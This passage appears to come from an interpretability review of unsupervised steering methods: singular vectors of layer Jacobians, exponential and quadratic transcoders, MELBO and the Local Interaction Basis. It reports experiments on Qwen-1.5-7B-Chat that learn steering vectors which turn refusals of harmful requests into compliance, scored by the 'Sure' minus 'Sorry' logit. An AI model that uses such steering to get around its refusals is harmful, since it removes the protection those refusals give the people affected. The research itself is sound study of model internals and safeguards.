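followed by normalisation, where $J$ is now the Jacobian of $\Delta$. For very small $R$, these are products with $J$ and $J^{\mathsf T}$ at the unperturbed point. At larger $R$, the curvature affects both. The final $p_\ell$ may overlap, because the algorithm does not make them orthogonal again after the last update.

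Mack compared the versions on Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat, with source layer 10 and target layer 20. He trained each on 2 to 16 harmful requests, chose the best of 512 vectors on a validation set and tested it on 100 other requests. The score was the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "Sorry". The exponential version scored highest, at around 8, and the quadratic version scored nearly as high. The exact linear version scored about −6.

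Mack also computed singular vectors after reducing the target activations to 32 random combinations. This version needs less computation and also scored close to 8, which he takes as further evidence against orthogonality. But its source vectors are orthogonal to one another, as the exact version's are, so orthogonality at the source can't be the whole reason for the exact version's low score.

The learned vectors overlap. Mack found 240 exponential vectors that scored above 5 and generally made the model comply. The average absolute cosine between pairs was 0.36, compared with about 0.01 for random directions in that space. Combining them into their leading singular vector gave a score of 10.3, above their average of 7.9 but below the best individual score of 14.2. Part of the gap between 10.3 and 14.2 may be luck, because 14.2 is the highest of 240 scores.

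Ayyub and Strand later found that singular vectors came close to MELBO, whose objective is nearly the same as the exponential transcoder's. This is hard to reconcile with the large gap Mack found, but the two comparisons used different models and behaviours. Mack also averaged the responses over positions and prompts before taking the Jacobian, which lets opposite effects cancel, while Ayyub and Strand's main experiments used one prompt and kept the positions separate. Running Ayyub and Strand's version on Mack's requests, with the same number of candidate vectors, would show how much of the gap comes from averaging and how much from orthogonality.

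### Image generators and language models

Orthogonal directions have worked better for images. In the face generator of Ramesh and colleagues, $v_3$ changed the length of the fringe, $v_4$ and $v_5$ the background colour, and $v_6$ and $v_7$ the hair colour. Haas and colleagues found directions in a diffusion model that opened or closed the eyes or raised the eyebrows. Each of these directions came from a single image but had a similar effect on other images.

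One possible reason is that edits to different parts of an image change different pixels, and changes that share no pixels are exactly orthogonal. This would satisfy half of Mack's condition. Nothing comparable separates the effects of two features in the middle layers of a language model.

Training can also produce the orthogonality. *Deep Causal Transcoding* credits Ramesh and colleagues with about 32 interpretable directions, but that result comes from a generator trained with an extra penalty that pushes the leading singular vectors to align with separate input coordinates. Even then, several attributes leaked into neighbouring coordinates. In another of their regularised generators, three coordinates all changed how dark the hair was and three others all affected smiling.

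*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq and colleagues, 2024) tested a related method that rewrites each layer's activations in a basis aligned with the singular vectors of the Jacobian between neighbouring layers, and drops directions that do not affect the output. The aim was to explain the network through features with few interactions between layers. The method achieved this on small networks for modular addition and image classification. On two language models, GPT2-small and a 1-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the interactions remained dense, and the features were no easier to interpret than those from principal component analysis, which uses only the variation in the activations.

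This failure is evidence against using singular vectors as a general dictionary of a language model's features, which is a harder task than finding a few useful steering vectors. Mack also notes that Bushnaq and colleagues used neighbouring layers, while he used layers far apart. The Sudoku results suggest that this distance matters, because a direction that one step strongly amplified had almost disappeared after sixteen steps.
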